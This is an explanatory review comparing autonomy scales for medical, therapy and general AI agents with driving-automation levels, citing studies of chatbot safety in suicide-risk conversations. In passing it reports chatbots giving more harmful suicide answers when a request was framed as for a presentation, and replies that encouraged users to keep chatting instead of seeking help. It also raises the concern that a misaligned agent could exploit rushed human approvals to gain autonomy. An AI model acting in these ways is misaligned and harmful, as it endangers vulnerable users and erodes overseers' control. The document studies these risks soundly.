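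Liu and colleagues tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao with eight five-message sequences they had written, each escalating to acute suicide risk. In an ordinary conversation, the chatbots recommended suitable help in time in 12 of 24 cases. They did so in 21 of 24 when each prompt instead included everything the user had disclosed so far, with an instruction to consider all of it. The ordinary conversations contained the same disclosures, so having the information was not enough. The instruction may explain part of the difference. The gap was widest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT, but the results for individual chatbots are uncertain because there were only eight sequences.

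The closest match to Example B is an experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues summarise. Kalinich's team inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts into real psychotherapy transcripts, after 0 to 200 turns. The models detected suicidal thoughts less reliably when they appeared later in the conversation. A tenth message is early in that range, but a course of insomnia treatment could run to hundreds of messages.

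Experts may disagree about when a conversation goes wrong, which is much harder to agree on than whether a lane marking is missing. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tried to track how models' replies deteriorated from turn to turn in *DistressBench*, a set of test conversations about crises. They abandoned the attempt because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they rated only the final reply.

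Human professionals also miss suicide risk. Peart and colleagues cite an inquiry into 1,538 people in the UK who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. An operating domain that excludes suicidal patients therefore depends on a judgement that trained staff often get wrong.

### Evidence from real use

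Invented conversations may be a poor guide to how people write. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that scans for signs of risk, did not respond.

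To find such misses, the researchers had a language model search the conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. In 77 of those, Ash had still given the user a crisis line or similar resource. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude from this that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only about 1% of the sample involved any risk, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Ash fails a person at risk. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

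Chatbots also have to recognise requests they should not fulfil. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated an established test with blatantly dangerous requests, Ash and six general-purpose models responded safely nearly every time. In another test, when the prompt claimed the material was for a presentation, Ash's rate of harmful answers about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%, while GPT-5's went from 12% to 13%. These tests do not cover more ordinary requests outside a chatbot's domain, such as an insomnia patient asking whether to stop taking an antidepressant.

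### Limits set case by case

Another approach is to decide case by case whether the system may act alone, instead of fixing the whole domain in advance. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose sorting cases into three groups: those where the software's answer is final, those where a clinician works without the software, and those where a clinician sees the software's answer and then decides.

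One proposal uses the example of COBIx, a program that examines images of bowel biopsies. Bowel biopsies make up about a tenth of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. COBIx first rejects blurred images and samples from the wrong part of the gut, which go to a pathologist. It then classifies the remaining biopsies as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Under the proposal, COBIx could report some normal biopsies by itself if its confidence is high enough. Serious findings would go to a pathologist regardless of the program's confidence.

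Besides confidence, Jia and colleagues consider the type of task, the patient's history, the consequences of the decision, and the errors that the software and the clinicians each tend to make. They add these criteria because software is often overconfident and because a confident answer can still be too important to leave unchecked. Earlier schemes relied mainly on confidence and the predicted result. One of them improved on unaided radiologists by 2.6% in sensitivity (the share of disease detected) and 1.0% in specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared).

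The method suits a biopsy better than a conversation because all the tissue is on the slide before the sorting begins. A patient can change the case with the next message, so a chatbot would have to sort it again after every reply. Jia and colleagues consider image analysis more suitable than intensive care, where patients' conditions vary widely and treatment needs adjusting in real time. Therapy has some of the same difficulty. Prescription renewal is more like the biopsy because Utah's chatbot works from a fixed set of answers.

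A threshold also needs a trustworthy measure of confidence. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked chatbots to rate their own confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underrated. No threshold based on these ratings would have caught any of the 23. Confidence scores calculated from a model's internal probabilities might work better. A rule that sends every mention of suicide to a person would not need a confidence score, though the chatbot would still have to recognise the mention.

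### How long a handover takes

A Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least several seconds after a handover request, but a chatbot may have to cover a far longer wait. Stamatis and colleagues cite median waits of 43 to 67 days for psychiatric services in the United States, where fewer than a fifth of psychiatrists can take new patients. Peart and colleagues report that 1.7 million people were on mental health waiting lists in England in 2025. In a survey of more than 14,000 people who used community mental health services there, 42% said their mental health got worse while they waited.

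Emergency services and crisis lines are much faster to reach because they do not require an appointment. A therapist on duty for the insomnia chatbot could be faster still, if the service pays for one. The therapist would still have to read the conversation before replying sensibly, whereas a driver can look up and see the road.

A chatbot has one advantage over a moving car: it can keep the person company while help is on its way. It should do this only until help arrives, because Liu and colleagues count it as a major safety error to present the conversation itself as adequate crisis care. The patient can also close the app at any moment, which is easier than getting out of a moving car.

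Who receives the handover matters as much as how long it takes. When a chatbot gives a suicidal patient a crisis line number, the patient has to make the call and explain everything again to a stranger. The chatbot has in effect handed the fallback to the person who needs help. SAE expects a Level 3 user to be qualified and able to perform the fallback, but a suicidal patient may not meet either condition.

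### The trouble with Level 3

Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-step scale of 1978, and Toshiyuki Inagaki published a critique of the definition of Level 3 driving automation in 2019. Their main objection is that it relies on a person to respond properly to a handover request, when the person may not manage to do so in time. A chatbot that alerts a therapist raises the same problem if the therapist is with another patient.

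Level 3 cars have also sold poorly. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in 2022, and from the end of 2024 German regulators allowed it to drive at up to 95 km/h. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, Mercedes has since removed it from the updated S-Class. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

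BMW followed Mercedes in early 2026, dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. Personal Pilot L3 cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand, heise online reports. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) similarly explains that the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in few situations. Stellantis is making a similar move, according to Carscoops. Regulators have not given up on Level 3, which China's draft standard of June 2026 still covers.

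The carmakers' stated reasons are commercial, and none of this proves that drivers failed to take over when asked. However, TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. BMW's replacement requires the driver to supervise, but it can do more than the Level 3 system. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, for a fraction of the Level 3 system's cost.

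Chatbot makers face a similar trade-off. If a therapist watches every session, a chatbot can accept a wider range of patients, because it does not have to detect every danger itself. A chatbot that works alone and calls for help needs a narrower domain, good detection and someone ready to answer. These requirements may outweigh the therapist time it saves.

### What could count as a safe stop

A parked car is fairly safe because most of the danger came from its movement. In a conversation about suicide or chest pain, the danger comes from the person's condition, which continues after the chatbot stops responding. A safe stop for a chatbot therefore has to leave the person safer, or at least in contact with someone who can help.

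Refusing to continue does neither. Liu and colleagues class ending a conversation abruptly without a safe alternative as a major safety error, and they count a refusal as appropriate only if it also directs the person to suitable help. A refusal may also discourage people from asking again. Peart and colleagues cite interviews with women who had experienced domestic abuse, some of whom stopped seeking help after doctors responded dismissively. A chatbot's refusal may not have the same effect, but the person using it may be just as reluctant to speak up.

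The usual alternative is to provide the number of a crisis line. California requires the makers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services, and New York has a similar law. However, a chatbot can fail to show the referral. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and its crisis banner appeared for only four. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description covered only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which were irrelevant to the danger.

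Users who are shown a crisis number may not call it. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the chatbot provided crisis resources, whether or not the user contacted anyone. In one of the three failures, Ash gave no number to a user who wanted to self-harm, but it calmed the user, who later wrote that the urge had passed. Stamatis and colleagues were right to count this as a failure, since the urge could have returned, but the example shows that giving someone a number is different from making them safer.

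A chatbot could stay in the conversation, asking about safety and steering the person towards help, but it may end up replacing that help. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, participants played fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor per message, such as losing a job and then feeling hopeless about finding another. According to Peart and colleagues, the chatbots became more likely to acknowledge the risk after several disclosures, but 14% of their replies still encouraged the user to keep interacting. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations grow longer, so an open-ended chat is a poor place to wait for help.

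The strongest measure is for the chatbot to summon help itself. Grabb and colleagues asked in 2024 whether people would expect such systems to send an ambulance, message emergency contacts or prepare the paperwork for involuntary hospital treatment. Summoning help comes closest to what a driverless car does when it parks and calls for assistance, and it does not rely on the patient to act. But it can override the patient's wishes, and a false alarm could send emergency responders to someone who only wanted to sleep better. In the random sample of Ash conversations, the language model that searched for risk flagged 11, but clinicians found no risk in five of them. That error rate is acceptable when a clinician reads each flagged conversation first, but much less acceptable if every flag sends an ambulance.

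For chest pain at home, the obvious stopping state is advice to call an ambulance, but a chatbot that gives this advice too readily would burden emergency services and frighten people with minor complaints. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health already recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about problems that people could safely monitor at home. It usually suggested a scheduled doctor's visit and never sent anyone to an emergency department.

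In the other examples, stopping is safe only while there is time left. The prescription chatbot can decline a renewal and refer the patient to a doctor. This is safe if the patient has two weeks of tablets left, but may not be if they have only two days' worth. If the tenant's chatbot stops and recommends a lawyer, the deadline on the eviction notice still applies.

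## Autonomy scales proposed for medicine and psychotherapy

Most autonomy scales for medical AI run from software that informs a clinician to software that treats patients on its own, but their tiers measure different things. The same chatbot can move up one scale because its developers gave it a new skill, and up another because a hospital stopped checking its work.

### Scales that follow the driving levels

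Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak published an early five-level autonomy scale in 2020, when people usually sorted medical software into two classes, assistive and fully autonomous. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) lists the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The last three names match SAE International's Levels 3 to 5.

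Bitterman, Aerts and Mak set a system's level by who watches for medical events and responds to them, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrow the system's medical field and patient population are. These criteria correspond to monitoring, fallback and operating domain in J3016, which their scale follows more closely than most later ones do. They doubted that Level 5, a system that works alone in any medical setting, would arrive soon, because each new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation.

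Festor and colleagues number their levels from 0 to 4 and define them by how the software and the person reach a decision and who is responsible for it. They illustrate each level with a car and with software that sets drug doses. The last column of the table adds the closest match in J3016.

| Level | Who decides | In a car | In drug dosing | Who is responsible | Nearest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
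| 0 | Person, without AI | No assistance | Standard care | Human | 0 |
| 1 | Person, who may consult the AI | Satellite navigation | Clinicians can see the AI's recommendation | Human | 0 |
| 2 | AI, with a person watching throughout | Lane following, with the driver's hands on the wheel | AI changes doses while doctors continually check | Human | 2 |
| 3 | AI, with a person available | Car that asks the person behind the wheel for help | AI changes doses and alerts staff when it is unsure | AI | 3 |
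| 4 | AI, with no human backup | Car with no driving controls | AI changes doses alone | AI | 4 |

A Level 4 system on this scale must handle every situation within its defined scope of use, much as SAE's Level 4 does within its operating domain. The scale has no equivalent of SAE's Level 5, and Festor and colleagues question whether even their own Level 4 would ever be desirable in health care. They add that a level has meaning only for a given task and environment. A robot that mows a lawn badly does less harm than a car that drifts out of its lane, even if both are equally autonomous.

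Some of their examples were already in hospitals or in development in 2021. Software that detects strokes in brain scans and alerts a doctor is at Level 1. A machine that adjusts an anaesthetic during surgery is at Level 2, because an anaesthetist watches it throughout and can take over. Level 3 includes ventilators that adapt to patients to help them breathe unaided sooner.

Festor and colleagues also use "autonomy" in a second sense, in which a system is autonomous only if it isn't working to a precise specification. The anaesthetic machine isn't autonomous in this sense, because a doctor tells it what concentration of the drug to maintain. The group's AI Clinician, which learned from past cases how to dose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for severe infections, would choose its own strategy. The table would still put both systems at the same level if a doctor watched them equally closely.

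The responsibility column is harder to defend. Festor and colleagues list "AI" as responsible at Levels 3 and 4, but Verdicchio and Perin argue that software cannot bear responsibility because it is not aware of a decision as its own. They argue that people can suspend, reprogram or destroy a system that causes harm, but the duties stay with those who designed, made, sold and used it, so they oppose fully automated systems in medicine. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak avoid the problem by assigning liability to people. They would hold the clinician liable when software only assists, and they cite the American Medical Association's recommendation that developers answer for errors by autonomous systems. At Level 3, liability would depend on whether the software made the error or the clinician made it after stepping in as backup.

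For psychotherapy, Stade and colleagues reduced the scale to three stages. They compare assistive AI to automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, collaborative AI to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and fully autonomous AI to vehicles that drive without human oversight. On SAE's scale, the assistive features are at Level 0, the collaborative features are at Level 1 or 2, and the driverless vehicles are at Level 4 or 5, so no stage corresponds to Level 3.

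Insomnia treatment shows how the stages differ. An assistive chatbot might collect a week of sleep-diary entries before an ordinary therapy session. A collaborative one might summarise the diary, draft a sleep schedule and explain the reasons for it. The therapist would review and adapt this work before discussing it with the patient. In a more advanced form of the collaborative stage, the therapist watches the chatbot live and takes over when necessary, as in Example B. A fully autonomous chatbot would deliver the whole course of treatment.

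In the scale by Stade and colleagues, the work also gets harder from stage to stage. Assessment becomes more integrated, techniques become more abstract, and treatment moves from standard programmes to ones tailored to the individual. However, they expect developers to automate highly structured treatments sooner than flexible ones, and their example of full autonomy is a course of insomnia therapy, which they elsewhere class as structured. A chatbot could therefore reach the last stage in independence while still doing fairly simple work.

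They are unsure whether complete automation is the right goal. A bond with a chatbot might affect a patient's relationships or social skills, and nobody has settled who would be responsible for malpractice. They suggest that assistive or collaborative systems may be more appropriate in the short and medium term.

### Breadth, role and evidence

Grabb and colleagues describe a range of autonomy without numbered steps and define it without reference to driving. Systems at the low end perform a narrow set of tasks and need human approval for most of their actions, while those at the high end perform a broad set and need approval for far fewer. The tasks are triage, diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation, so software that only writes up appointments is at the low end.

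Their example of a high-level system uses records, questionnaires and reported symptoms to sort a clinic's waiting list of people with depressive symptoms by urgency and diagnosis. It gives supportive therapy to people whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis, and both therapy and medication management to those with mild depression. Patients with moderate or severe depression also see a clinician in person.

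The range of tasks a system performs can vary independently of whether it needs approval, though. Utah's prescription chatbot (Example C) has one narrow task but, as designed, needs no approval for a routine renewal. Another system could do all five tasks but wait for a signature each time. Grabb and colleagues offer no rule for deciding which of the two is more autonomous.

They say such a system should, in order of priority, prevent harm to the user, prevent harm to others, avoid telling users what they want to hear, respect their decisions about their own health, and encourage them to flourish. The order may have to change with the situation, and the people involved may disagree about it. A clinic worried about lawsuits might want a chatbot that never discusses suicide, while a patient might need to talk about it. A clinician who approves every message can resolve the conflict each time,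 but a system with high autonomy would often have to resolve it alone.

Imel, Creed and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy*, group systems by the work they do. The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* describes the four categories:

- Category A covers scripted chatbots, which follow decision trees through text that people wrote in advance.
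- Category B covers AI that reviews therapists' sessions and gives them feedback or ratings.
- Category C covers AI that suggests phrasing or techniques to a therapist, who delivers the care.
- Category D covers AI that generates its own replies and treats patients directly, possibly under supervision.

Vivek Srikumar, a co-author, compares this range to the one between driver assistance and self-driving cars. The comparison works for Categories B to D, but Category A is out of place because a scripted chatbot talks to patients, possibly with no therapist present, whereas a Category B system never talks to patients. Stade and colleagues describe Woebot as a scripted chatbot, so it belongs in Category A even though nobody read its users' messages in real time. People can check every line of a scripted chatbot before a patient sees it, which makes it more predictable than a Category D system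 but doesn't necessarily mean that anyone supervises its conversations more closely.

Srikumar asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version of a tool when less risky ones, such as note-taking software, already help clinicians. Imel similarly favours Category B, arguing that evaluating therapy sessions by hand is so slow that it rarely happens. He has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Lyssn, which develops AI-based quality-improvement programmes for behavioural health services.

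In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) use tiers to decide what evidence a medical language model needs. At L0 the model gives general information, such as what magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is, without advice about a particular patient. At L1 it organises existing information, for example by extracting a medication list from a discharge note. At L2 it assesses whether MRI is appropriate for a given patient. At L3 it collects earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign.

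Each tier needs different tests. An L0 answer needs to be accurate, complete and readable. At L1, evaluators check whether the model has extracted the right facts and whether its sources support its statements. An L2 model also needs sound reasoning, reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, and a low rate of recommendations that break guidelines or ignore a patient's other conditions. For L3, evaluators have to examine the system's actions, including every order and its details, and keep a record of who approved what. Each tier keeps the risks of the tiers below it, so an L3 system that drafts orders flawlessly can still fail because it invented a fact.

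Ye and colleagues also argue against judging models by average accuracy. They would prefer a system that handles 20% of cases with 99% accuracy and refers the rest to clinicians over one that handles 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the first system would make about two errors and the second about 160, but the first would leave clinicians with 800 cases instead of 200.

At the top level of their scale, a clinician still signs the order. They expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps under a standing policy, without a signature for each, but the scale has no level for such systems. Despite the similar name, L3 gives the machine less independence than SAE's Level 3, since a Level 3 car steers and brakes without waiting for approval.

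### Grading skill

*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for chatbots in psychiatry, psychotherapy and counselling. The levels describe what a system can do and how long it can keep a treatment coherent.

| Level | Coherent over | Typical skills | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, knowledge | No span of time | Answering exam questions and explaining conditions | No real therapy takes place |
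| 2, elementary | One session | Single techniques, such as questioning an unhelpful belief | Therapist structures and oversees treatment |
| 3, integration | Weeks | Linking techniques across sessions and forming a basic picture of the case | Continuous oversight |
| 4, saturation | Months | Most of the treatment in standard cases | Occasional supervision, for example in a crisis |
| 5, mastery | The whole course of care, or parts of a life | Almost all cases, including rare ones | None, in theory |

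Systems at higher levels also plan further ahead. A Level 2 system decides what to ask next in a conversation, a Level 3 system decides how to proceed from one session to another, and a Level 4 system plans the course of therapy. In July 2026, Schuster and colleagues called Level 5 purely hypothetical given the technology of the time, though they noted that past forecasts had often underestimated progress.

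They distinguish skill from clinical effectiveness. A system might perform every technique well and still help patients less than a human therapist, perhaps because it has no lived experience. Conversely, a fairly simple program can treat patients alone and do some good. Based on research on internet-based therapy, they expect therapist-guided treatment to remain more effective for the foreseeable future.

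That last point is a problem for their own table, because if a simple program can work unsupervised, a system's skill does not determine how much supervision it gets. The last column is therefore best read as a judgement about how much supervision each level of skill needs.

### The argument against the driving comparison

Schuster and colleagues accept J3016 as a rough guide to possible stages of progress, but they think it is misleading beyond that because driving and therapy involve different information and have different purposes.

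A self-driving car has to process large amounts of mostly spatial data and react within milliseconds. Schuster and colleagues cite an estimate of a terabyte of sensor data an hour, while speech carries far less than a gigabyte. Conversation is hard because words are ambiguous and the listener has to infer intentions that the speaker leaves unsaid. A patient who describes the week as "fine" may have had a good week or may want to avoid the subject.

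Meaning also depends on the patient's history, whereas a stop sign means the same thing to every driver. In one of their examples, a chatbot knows that Kiara is the patient's partner, that they usually run together on Wednesdays, and that the patient finishes work early on Fridays. It can then suggest asking Kiara to go for an extra run on Friday. A system has to collect facts like these, update them and relate them to one another throughout treatment.

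Success is also harder to judge in therapy than in driving. A chess or Go program can practise against itself and learn from the result, and developers of self-driving cars have explored training in simulation. Therapy is less formally specified, depends more on context, and has few stable or objective measures of success. Early attempts to train chatbots on simulated patients suffer from repetitive responses, shallow dialogue and trouble judging which conversations went well.

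Schuster and colleagues also argue that driving automation and therapy have different end goals. At Level 4, a driver becomes a passive passenger, but therapy works only if the patient takes an active part. An ideal AI therapist would therefore aim for as much effective engagement as possible, using techniques such as guided discovery, confrontation and motivational interviewing. They call this "agentic guidance capability", the ability of an AI agent to help people act for themselves. They found no studies of AI therapy that measured effective engagement rather than time spent or messages sent.

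They add that therapy chatbots have spread through unregulated use, which gives developers a large supply of real conversations. In a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine, 2.8% had used language models for psychological support, compared with 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist.

Much of this argument is about how hard therapy is to automate. J3016 does not measure difficulty, and even simple airport shuttles can be Level 4. The differences in data and meaning between therapy and driving are good reasons not to use the progress of cars to predict when AI therapists will arrive, but one can still ask who does which part of the work.

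The point about knowledge is a more serious objection. A Level 3 or Level 4 system has to detect when it is approaching its limits, and in therapy even experts may disagree about where those limits are. The clinicians who rated conversations turn by turn for *DistressBench* disagreed about this.

The argument about passive passengers is only half right. An AI therapist takes over the human therapist's work, so therapists could step back while patients stayed as active as ever in their treatment, without supervising the software. Still, a passenger's effort doesn't determine whether a taxi arrives, whereas a patient who ignores the sleep schedule will probably go on sleeping badly. A scale that divides the work between a clinician and a machine leaves out the patient's share.

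Schuster and colleagues also apply the driving scheme literally to show that it gives odd results. Waymo's Level 4 cars have remote operators who, they say, can take over in ambiguous situations. They argue that, by analogy, internet therapy with a human guide on request might already count as Level 4, since it needs little human support and achieves results comparable to face-to-face treatment. But under J3016, a feature that relies on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that most internet therapy programmes are fairly static. A programme that presents the same lessons whatever the patient writes resembles ordinary cruise control, which is not driving automation under J3016.

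Neither Stade and colleagues nor Srikumar applies the standard so literally. Stade and colleagues use cars to illustrate a continuum, and Srikumar uses them to explain that different degrees of automation carry different risks. The objections don't undermine either use. Schuster and colleagues also criticize the three-stage scale for relying more on metaphor than on psychiatric benchmarks, which is fair. Their criticism that it assumes fairly linear progress is less fair, because Stade and colleagues wrote that progress might not be linear. A more serious weakness of the three stages is that they have no counterpart to the driving standard's Level 3. Schuster and colleagues cover that case with their Level 4 system, which works mostly alone and calls for a therapist when necessary.

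### Preparing an action and carrying it out

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) sort systems into five tiers according to who has the authority to execute an action and whether a person authorises it in the individual case. At A0 the software only provides information, and at A1 it also gives advice. At A2 it carries out an action once a person has confirmed it, at A3 it acts by itself within set limits, and at A4 it manages care independently and adapts as it goes. They also describe each system by its influence on the decision, how far its actions extend over time, and how much its scope can adapt.

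Each level applies to a task paired with an action in a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. A hospital assistant might be at A1 when it comments on a blood test, A2 when it drafts an order for another test, and A3 when it sends the patient a reminder without asking anyone. SAE similarly assigns levels to features, not whole cars.

The action-enablement boundary, Liu and Liu's term for the line between A1 and A2, is one of the two boundaries that matter most. Suppose software advises a doctor to raise a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug. At A1, it only gives the advice, and the doctor has to write the prescription. At A2, it also prepares the prescription, ready to send, but cannot release it until a person gives explicit and informed authorisation for that patient.

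The boundary matters even though the patient gets the same drug either way. Writing a prescription requires a doctor to think at least briefly about the drug, the dose and the patient, whereas a doctor who receives a finished one can send it with a click. Ye and colleagues, who draw a similar line between L2 and L3, point out that prepared orders also save doctors the work of turning advice into orders by hand and avoid the risk of copying errors. A2 requires informed authorisation, so a doctor who approves fifty prescriptions unread has not met its conditions.

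Liu and Liu call the boundary between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. At A3, the software can send the prescription without anyone approving that case at the time. For example, a hospital might give the software advance permission to raise doses by one step for adults with normal kidney function, and the software then applies that permission to each patient who qualifies.

J3016 has no equivalent of the delegation boundary because nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel in advance. The closest match is in Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale of 1978. At step 5 the computer acts if the person approves, which fits A2. At step 6 it announces an action, then carries it out unless the person stops it in time. Silence is not explicit authorisation, so a system at step 6 is at A3.

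Utah's prescription chatbot can change tier without any change to its software. It is at A2 while a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and at A3 once routine renewals go directly to the pharmacy. Under SAE's rule for prototypes, it would have had its final level from the first day. Liu and Liu's approach is more useful to a patient or an inspector, who needs to know whether anyone is checking renewals now.

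Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. They also propose a "scope of practice" that records a system's permissions and a safety case that links those permissions to evidence. Their worked examples illustrate the classification but do not show that any system is safe, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same tiers.

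Other papers from 2026 extend the approach to dentistry, clinical robots and the rules on what doctors must tell patients. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) keeps SAE's numbering from 0 to 5 and turns the operating domain into a "clinical operating domain", which also covers how easily a dentist can reverse a procedure. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting a clinical robot's autonomy separately for the robot's abilities, the AI's advice, the progress of the workflow and the authority that people keep. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026) proposes four levels to determine what doctors must tell patients, based on a system's autonomy in clinical decisions and its effect on the doctor-patient relationship.

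### Where the example systems fall

The table applies four of the scales to Examples A to D. Stade and colleagues designed theirs for psychotherapy, so applying it to the other examples goes beyond its intended use.

| Example | Festor and colleagues | Stade and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diagnosis adviser | Level 1 | Collaborative | L2 | A1 |
| B, insomnia therapy with a therapist watching | Level 2 | Collaborative | No tier, as replies need no signature | A3 |
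| C, prescription renewal as designed | Level 3 | Fully autonomous, though for one task | No tier, as renewals need no signature | A3 |
| D, chest pain at home | Level 1 | Fully autonomous, though it only advises | L2, but with no clinician to review the advice | A1 |

The scales disagree most clearly about the insomnia chatbot. Festor and colleagues would put it below the prescription chatbot because a therapist watches throughout and can take over. Liu and Liu's definitions put both at the same level because nobody approves individual replies or prescription renewals. A therapist who is watching may prevent the next bad reply, but the patient has already read the last one. That may not matter much for a sleep tip, but it could for a clumsy answer to a remark about suicide.

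The diagnosis adviser and the home chatbot share a tier on three of the four scales because both give advice and leave the action to someone else, whether a doctor or a frightened user who may be having a heart attack. Festor and colleagues assume a clinical team that could manage without the software, and Ye and colleagues assume a clinician who reviews its recommendations. The fourth scale, from Stade and colleagues, separates the two systems because its stages depend on whether a professional oversees the work.

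Schuster and colleagues' scale leaves out prescribing and decision support, so it covers only the insomnia chatbot. The chatbot would be at Level 2 if it could manage a single session, and might reach Level 3 or 4 if it could adapt the treatment over weeks or months. Its level would not change if the therapist were no longer present, because its skills would be the same. On Festor and colleagues' scale, the same change would move it to Level 3 if the therapist stayed on call, or to Level 4 if nobody did.

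The scales disagree largely because they have different purposes. Schuster and colleagues want better tests of therapeutic skill, so they grade skill. Festor and colleagues want to assure safety, so they need to know who decides and who is responsible. Liu and Liu want to govern what software may do in a clinic, so they grade permission. Their tiers would be of little use to a developer choosing what to test next, as would Schuster and colleagues' levels to a hospital deciding whether software may send prescriptions overnight.

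Confusion is likely when level numbers are quoted without their definitions. Level 4 needs no human backup on SAE's scale or Festor and colleagues', but on Schuster and colleagues' scale it still needs a therapist in a crisis. A clinic told only that a therapy chatbot is "Level 4" would not know whether to keep a therapist on call. At the top of the scales, SAE's Level 5 has no limits on its operating domain, while Shujaat's works only in a highly restricted one.

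## Autonomy scales for AI agents in general and for legal and financial advice

Medical autonomy scales usually refer to a clinician. Scales for AI agents (software that uses tools to act, for example by filling in a web form or sending a message) have to cover every kind of work, so they refer to a "user" or a "principal" instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* explains that people want such scales because "AI agent" can mean a chatbot that suggests replies for someone to review or a system that makes financial transactions without approval.

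### Levels named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. The user is the person or AI system that makes the initial request. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

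Their five levels are named after the user's role. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to renew a patient's blood-pressure prescription, and the agent can do the whole job alone.

| Level and user's role | How the renewal goes | Control the doctor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The doctor decides what to check and writes the prescription. The agent looks up the last dose when asked. | Full control of the work |
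| L2, collaborator | The agent checks for interactions and drafts the prescription while the doctor phones the patient about side effects. | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3, consultant | The agent plans and carries out the renewal, but asks whether a slightly high potassium result matters for this patient. | Can give advice, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
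| L4, approver | The agent does the work and asks for a yes or no before sending the prescription, because the doctor chose that step in advance. | Approves or rejects certain steps and helps if the agent is stuck |
| L5, observer | The agent sends the prescription, and the doctor can read about it in a log. | An emergency off-switch |

The agent is equally capable in every row. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is therefore a design decision, and that a highly capable agent can be useful at any level. A weaker agent might also work alone if its task is simple and well defined. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) measures autonomy differently, with levels that rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code.

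Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L4 for work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Exceptions might include a sealed simulation, or a task so complex that human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

At L4, they worry that users will approve actions without paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. The agent also has to identify which actions are important enough to need approval. If it misses a dangerous interaction, it may never flag it for the doctor.

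The five levels don't define an operating domain or a safe stop. An L4 agent makes something like a handover request when it meets an obstacle it can't get past. An L5 agent keeps trying until it solves the problem or finds a way around it, whereas a driverless car that can't continue pulls over. A renewal agent that finds a blood test missing should act more like the car and stop.

### Certifying a level

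Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Specifying the environment brings back part of the operating domain used in driving automation. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will not exceed a given level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. For example, a certificate for an agent that renews prescriptions would no longer be valid if the agent gained a tool for starting new drugs.

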